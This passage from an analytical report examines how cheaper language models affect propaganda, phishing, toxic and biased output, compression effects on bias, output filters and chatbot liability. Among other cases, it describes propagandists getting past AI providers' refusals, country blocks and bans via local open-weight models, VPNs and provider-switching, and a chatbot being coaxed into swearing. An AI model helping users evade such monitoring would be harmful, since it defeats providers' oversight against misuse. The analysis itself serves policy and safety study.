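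A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser assumed that getting around each ban takes half an hour to two hours of work, worth about $7 at Russian wages. If propagandists had no other model, a provider with a 4% chance of detecting each output could make human writers cheaper than the model. If the chance of detection were below 0.1%, monitoring would hardly affect propagandists' costs.

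Open-weight models weaken this defence because nobody can close the user's account. If propagandists had no alternative to a hosted model, ideal monitoring could add up to about $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. If an open-weight model worked 90% as well as the hosted one, monitoring could add less than $250,000 before they switched. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and propagandists don't need the best model to write short posts.

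Recent cases suggest that operators can get around an AI company's refusals, blocks and bans. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the operators apparently went ahead without it. In their status reports, they mentioned running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. In the October cases, the Russian and Iranian users got past OpenAI's country blocks with VPNs, which hide a user's location. A group banned by one company can also turn to another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation on Anthropic's models to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before.

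Bans and monitoring are still useful. The user behind the campaign against Takaichi later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. The operators of the data centre campaign used an American model although Chinese ones were available. Musser had expected something like this, since propagandists may prefer a convenient tool to the cheapest one. As long as some propagandists choose convenience, providers can discover operations and warn platforms and the authorities.

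### Can cheap detection keep up?

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2024 experiment, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked its purpose.

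The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the model rarely raises them. A model that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of passing all 18. Even a much lower error rate would matter in a real inbox. If one email in 1,000 is phishing and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, users get about ten false alarms for every phishing email it catches.

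Czybik and colleagues tested a university's commercial spam filter on their emails, and it flagged one out of 3,949. For the click-rate experiment, they had the filter let their emails through. The test shows how poorly existing filters handle personal emails, though a language model might have caught more. Czybik and colleagues also note that filters can detect patterns in a campaign, such as reused sender names, even when the text looks harmless.

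Checking an email costs much less than writing one. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price, reading a 500-token email and returning a short verdict costs about a hundredth of a cent, compared with 3 cents for a personalized phishing email in the field test. But the defender has to check the legitimate emails too. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, the defender spends 11 cents for every 3 cents the attacker spends. A simple classifier could sort out the easy cases first at almost no cost.

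A general price cut lowers costs for both attackers and defenders, so it doesn't clearly favour either. It helps defenders most where cost had kept them from using a good model for checking. Czybik and colleagues put more trust in measures that limit the damage after a click, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. These make a stolen password less useful, however little the email cost to write.

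### Rules based on training compute

Some AI laws single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Such a threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts.

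However, it can miss small models that are good enough for fraud. The largest models in the field test by Czybik and colleagues had 14 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter per training token. For a model of that size trained on ten trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (14 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

That is about a twelfth of the threshold, yet models of this size nearly tripled the click rate of generic emails. The gap also widens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given performance falls 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take about 6 × 10^23 in three years. Compression that makes a finished model cheaper to run doesn't count towards the threshold.

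The EU chose the threshold to identify the most capable models, not to stop phishing. The European Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the models in the field test would bring in many ordinary models that have little to do with fraud, and it would not affect copies people have already downloaded. Laws against fraud, and duties on banks and platforms to stop it, apply whichever model wrote the message.

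## Offensive and biased text that nobody intended

Spammers and propagandists choose what they write. A help desk that gives a customer a false refund rule, or a chatbot that repeats a stereotype, does harm that nobody planned. The amount of such text depends on two numbers:

harmful outputs = number of outputs × harm rate

If use grows 30-fold while the share of outputs that are harmful falls tenfold, the number of harmful outputs triples. Better training usually lowers that share, but compressing the model may raise it again.

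The same identity gives the drop in the harm rate needed to offset greater use. At a price elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 3.2, so the harm rate has to fall by 68% to keep the amount of harmful text constant. At an elasticity of 1, it has to fall by 90%.

### How researchers measure toxicity and bias

Nobody can read millions of outputs, so researchers usually give a model a fixed set of prompts and have a program score the answers. To measure toxicity, meaning hateful, insulting or threatening language, they use a classifier trained on comments that people have labelled. It scores each text from 0 to 1, and researchers often count anything above 0.5 as toxic. The classifier can reproduce the labellers' prejudices. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that such classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

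Fluency also affects toxicity scores. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned some models so heavily that the models no longer produced recognisable English. Their scores dropped almost to zero because the classifier did not rate gibberish as offensive.

A common test of bias is BBQ, a set of questions about short stories. A story might mention a grandfather and his grandson, followed by the question of which one struggled with a phone app. If the story doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is "can't tell". Suppose a model answers 100 such questions, and 20 answers follow the stereotype, 10 go against it and 70 are "can't tell". Xu and colleagues would score this as 20%, the share of stereotyped answers. BBQ's original formula subtracts the answers that go against the stereotype, which gives 10%. Because of such differences, scores from different papers often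 can't be compared.

Other tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. A model that favours the stereotype half the time gets the ideal score of 50, but so does a model that chooses at random. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization moved scores towards 50 while the models' written answers became more stereotyped. The models had become less confident in both kinds of sentence. Tests of the text a model writes are a better guide to its bias.

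Small tests give noisy results. One of the fairness tests that Marcuzzi and colleagues used has only 200 prompts about people's incomes. On that test, the gap between men and women in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, was 6.1 points before compression, 0.2 points after 4-bit quantization and 13.8 points after 8-bit quantization by the same method. The 8-bit version is less compressed and is unlikely to be damaged so much more than the 4-bit version, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

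### Falling rates and growing volume

In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Samuel Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had models continue each one 25 times. Even when the opening was harmless, GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation about half the time. The harm rate per output was much lower than that. If every opening were equally risky, a rate of 2.7% would be enough:

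1 − (1 − 0.027)^25 ≈ 0.5

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, traced offensive and biased text to models' training data, which comes from the web and over-represents some people's views. Models repeat those views fluently, so readers take the output for someone's considered opinion. Some of that output ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for the next model. If that is right, a larger volume today could also raise the harm rate later. Bender and colleagues did not measure the size of this effect.

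Developers have since made offensive answers much rarer by training models on examples of good ones. Xu and colleagues found that this brought toxicity close to zero in models from 2023, but did less to reduce stereotypes. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a bias score of 7.2 on the BBQ benchmark, and a version with the extra training scored 8.4.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. ChatGPT was then receiving roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so this could mean nearly 250,000 such responses daily. The estimate is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of bias.

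Rates from tests can be thousands of times higher. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested two small reasoning models that DeepSeek released in January 2025, using prompts designed to draw out toxic text about particular groups. One model produced it 12.6% of the time and the other 53.8%. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so multiplying these rates by total use would give a number that is far too high. The identity needs a harm rate from real use, and few companies publish one.

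The right measure of volume is also unclear. Token counts such as OpenRouter's include agents' intermediate steps, which people rarely read. The number of answers people see has grown much more slowly, but probably still enough to outweigh a modest improvement in the models.

### What part low cost played in three chatbot failures

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its rules did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia and won in February 2024.

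Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been an older system without a generative model. Cheap language models therefore probably had nothing to do with the case. The airline presumably used a chatbot because it cost less than staff, but much simpler programs already cost less than staff.

The delivery company DPD had a similar embarrassment in Britain in January 2024. A customer who couldn't get help with a missing parcel persuaded its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Price doesn't seem to have contributed directly here either. The case also shows that counting outputs is a limited way to measure harm, because this one conversation hurt DPD when hundreds of thousands of people saw it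 on social media.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that a change to the instructions given to the model, in force for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. One of the instructions was not to be afraid of offending people.

The change of instructions caused the failure by raising Grok's harm rate, and a more expensive model with the same instructions could have behaved just as badly. But xAI could let Grok reply publicly to anyone who mentioned it only because each reply cost very little, so the low cost contributed to the number of offensive posts.

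### How a stable average can hide damage

Compression could do damage that average test results don't show, although developers would notice if it made a model much more offensive overall. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users, and compression raises the model's error rate for that group from 10% to 20% without affecting anyone else. Overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

The best-known evidence for this worry is in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), which tested an image classifier, not a language model. The classifier learned to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Removing 95% of the model's parameters lowered its accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but it wrongly labelled men as blond 49.5% more often than before,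 and women 6.3% more often.

The rate at which men were wrongly labelled blond rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate of about 4.4% for women. The rate of failing to recognise blond hair rose by about 5 percentage points for men, from an already high 63%, and by nearly 8 points for women. The experiment is good evidence that pruning spreads errors unevenly, but weaker evidence that the rarer group always loses more.

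Hooker and colleagues attribute the pattern to the rarity of the cases. A model needs only a few general rules to classify most pictures correctly, and it uses other parameters for unusual ones. A pruning method that preserves overall accuracy therefore loses accuracy on the unusual pictures first. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, a follow-up study from 2023, found that careful pruning and further training could avoid the added bias even after removing up to 90% of the parameters.

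Quantization can also change many of a language model's answers while barely changing its overall accuracy. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Dutta and colleagues found that 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after quantization, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. If six answers in 100 go from right to wrong and five go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only one percentage point even though 11 answers have changed.

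Changes in bias can cancel out in the same way. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 tests. Even where the average bias score didn't change significantly, up to 21% of answers did. Across all the models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. In the quantized versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%.

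Nobody has found a rule that predicts which groups will face more bias when a model is compressed. When Xu and colleagues quantized Llama 2 to 8 bits, its bias score for age rose by 9.4 points, while its score for combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 methods on three newer models and also found that bias rose for some groups and fell for others while the average stayed stable. A company whose customers are mostly elderly therefore learns little from an average bias score.

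Xu and colleagues found that Llama 2 predicted African American English less well than standard English, and that the gap remained at every level of compression. A model with half its parameters removed still predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English, so, as they point out, a speaker of standard English could get better service at half the price.

### Why quantization, pruning and distillation give different results

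Quantization alters every parameter slightly. This rarely affects a confident answer, but it can change an uncertain one in either direction. Hua and colleagues found that 10% to 20% of highly uncertain answers changed, compared with less than 2% of confident ones on most tests. Changes in bias should therefore go in both directions, and on average they did.

The number of bits matters. With 8-bit quantization, only about 2% of the average bias scores changed significantly. With the 4-bit methods, 9% to 13% did. Marcuzzi and colleagues' results for two models and AWQ, a method that protects the parameters with most influence on the output, show how much the model matters too:

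| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge test | Llama 3.1 8B: BBQ bias | Qwen 2.5 14B: knowledge test | Qwen 2.5 14B: BBQ bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 | 79.7 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit | 62.0 | 5.7 | 79.9 | 2.2 |
| 4-bit | 64.8 | 7.0 | 78.7 | 1.6 |
| 3-bit | 42.6 | 13.0 | 74.6 | 2.2 |

Compressed to 4 bits, the Llama model scored slightly better on the knowledge test, but its bias score nearly doubled. Anyone who checked only the knowledge test would have concluded that compression did no harm. The Qwen model showed no increase in bias even at 3 bits.

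This difference between models may explain why two studies disagree. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, tested three 13-billion-parameter models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, stereotypes and fairness. They concluded that 4-bit quantization was safe but 3-bit was not. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), however, found no systematic loss between 8 and 3 bits. The earlier study used Llama 2 and a relative of the first Llama, while the later one used Qwen 2.5, quantized with the GPTQ method of Frantar and colleagues.

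Pruning does more damage than quantization for the same reduction in size. Hong and colleagues halved the size of their models with each technique. For Llama 2 Chat, 8-bit quantization changed no score by more than 2.6 points out of 100. Three pruning methods lowered its toxicity score, where higher is safer, by 10 to 32 points, and its score on a knowledge test by 13 to 19 points.

But the same pruning methods raised the toxicity score of another model, Vicuna, by 9 to 12 points, and some pruned models score well on fairness too. *UniComp* (2026) attributes some of the good fairness scores to a loss of ability. A model that has become worse at following instructions would be less useful to customers, but it also doesn't comply when the test tries to force it to say which social group it prefers.

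Pruning can make a model misleading without making it offensive. When Wu and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model, its accuracy on factual questions fell from 26.0% to 2.3%. Qwen and Gemma models still scored 14.3% and 13.5%. More generally, compressed models often stayed confident when they got questions wrong that they had previously got right, so a user would have no warning of the error.

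Distillation trains a new model, which can be more or less fair than its teacher. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a small model may copy its teacher's skill but not its good behaviour because few of the training examples touch on ethics or common falsehoods, and the model's limited capacity goes to frequent patterns.

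Studies conflict on whether distillation increases or reduces bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gonçalves and Strubell in which distillation reduced bias in BERT-type models but also made them less effective. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) found that distillation can make a model less fair. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. If developers have removed only some of the teacher's bias, the student may amplify what is left.

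The training settings also affect how fair the student is. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) found that distillation significantly changed accuracy on up to 41% of the classes in image datasets. They also found that a high temperature, which spreads the teacher's probabilities more evenly over the possible answers, could make the student fairer than its teacher.

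The gap between groups can shrink even as a model gets worse for all of them. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that distilling speech recognition models narrowed the gaps between groups of speakers in 21 of 27 comparisons, but the error rate rose for every group. The gaps narrowed because the rise was proportionally smaller for the worst-served speakers.

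Better chips, caching and batching don't change the rate of harmful text, because the model's output stays essentially the same. But *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that shortening a reasoning model's intermediate steps typically worsened at least one of three measures of trustworthiness, though one method stayed close to the original model on all three.

These results let us compare the two parts of the identity. If 4-bit quantization cuts the price of a model to a quarter, use would grow two- to fourfold at an elasticity between 0.5 and 1. With the Llama model in the table, the number of stereotyped answers would grow 3.7- to 7.4-fold, because the bias score rises by a factor of 1.84. With the Qwen model it would grow 1.5- to 2.9-fold, even though the bias score falls. BBQ scores aren't harm rates in ordinary use, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest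 that extra use usually adds more harmful text than compression does, at least at 4 bits or more.

### Testing and repairing compressed models

A developer's published test results don't carry over to a compressed copy. Hua and colleagues ranked eight models by bias on one test before and after simple 4-bit quantization. Qwen 2.5 3B moved from fifth to first, and Llama 3.2 1B dropped from second to fourth. Whoever compresses a model therefore has to test it again.

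Running the tests is cheap. Hua and colleagues assembled about 85,000 questions. If each question and each answer takes 200 tokens, running all of them would cost about $24 at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, and running them on a small model on one's own machine would probably cost a similar amount. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* proposes counting the share of answers that change, which requires only the original model for comparison. A high share is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the new answers are worse.

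Rarer harms are more expensive to rule out. If a model produces no harmful output in n attempts, its harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one output in 100,000 is harmful therefore takes 300,000 outputs with no harmful ones among them. Generating these with Luna at 500 tokens each would cost $180, and paying people 25 cents to check each one would cost $75,000.

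The simplest fix is to compress less. Hua and colleagues recommend 8 bits over 4 where possible, although this doubles the memory the parameters need and roughly halves the maximum speed on a laptop. Quantizing a larger model can also be better than using a smaller one at higher precision. Xu and colleagues compared two models that need about the same memory, one with 13 billion parameters at 8 bits and one with 7 billion at 16 bits. The larger model scored 55.6% on a test of truthfulness and the smaller one 32.3%.

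Developers can also prune a model before its final training instead of afterwards, so the remaining parameters can adapt. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this improved performance and reduced toxicity but left the models more prone to stereotypes overall. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) explores a compromise in which different parts of a model use different numbers of bits.

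Shubham and colleagues slightly adjust the parameters of distilled models, using pairs of good and bad answers, and penalise any change in how the model handles unrelated text. Their method doesn't need the original training texts, which companies often don't release. On small GPT-2 models, it improved a measure of ethical judgment by 5% to 9% and one of truthfulness by 2% to 5%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. These gains are modest, the models date from 2019, and the tests did not cover social bias.

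### Output filters

A company can also leave the model as it is and have a second model check each answer. This check gets cheaper as models do. Checking a 500-token answer with GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 0.011 cents. That adds about a fifth to the cost of the answer if Luna wrote it, and less than 1% if the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol did.

False alarms cost more than the filter itself when people have to review them. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it stops 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Running the filter costs about $110. Having people review the flagged answers at 25 cents each adds about $2,500, while a second check by Sol adds about $30. Cheaper models therefore make a strict filter more affordable, provided that a better model rather than a person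 resolves most of the doubtful cases.

Filters also make mistakes. Hua and colleagues used a filter, Llama Guard 3, to mark biased text, and on some of their tests only 40% to 55% of the changes it reported were real. A filter that flags a dialect too often would also block more answers for the people who use it. A toxicity filter would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from giving a wrong answer, because the answer was polite. Catching that kind of error requires a program that compares each answer with the company's rules.

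### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's answer. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

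The payment was about 600 US dollars, enough to run a model for 6,000 help-desk contacts at 10 cents each. If one contact in 100,000 led to such a payment, the average cost per contact would rise by 0.6 cents. That gives a company only a weak incentive to be careful when a contact costs 10 cents, but a considerable one when it costs one cent. Cheaper models therefore make liability a larger share of a careless company's costs, even if the awards stay the same.

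A false statement about someone else is harder to sue over. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against him because the journalist hadn't believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had suffered no loss.

Stereotypes seldom give anyone a legal claim unless they affect a decision about a job, a loan or a home. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants, could face a discrimination claim as well as the employers. Liability thus works best against false promises to customers and badly against many slightly biased answers, because no single answer harms anyone enough for them to go to court.

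New European rules on defective products apply to software sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not insults or bad refund advice. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market can count as its manufacturer. Courts have not yet decided whether that includes a company that quantizes someone else's model.
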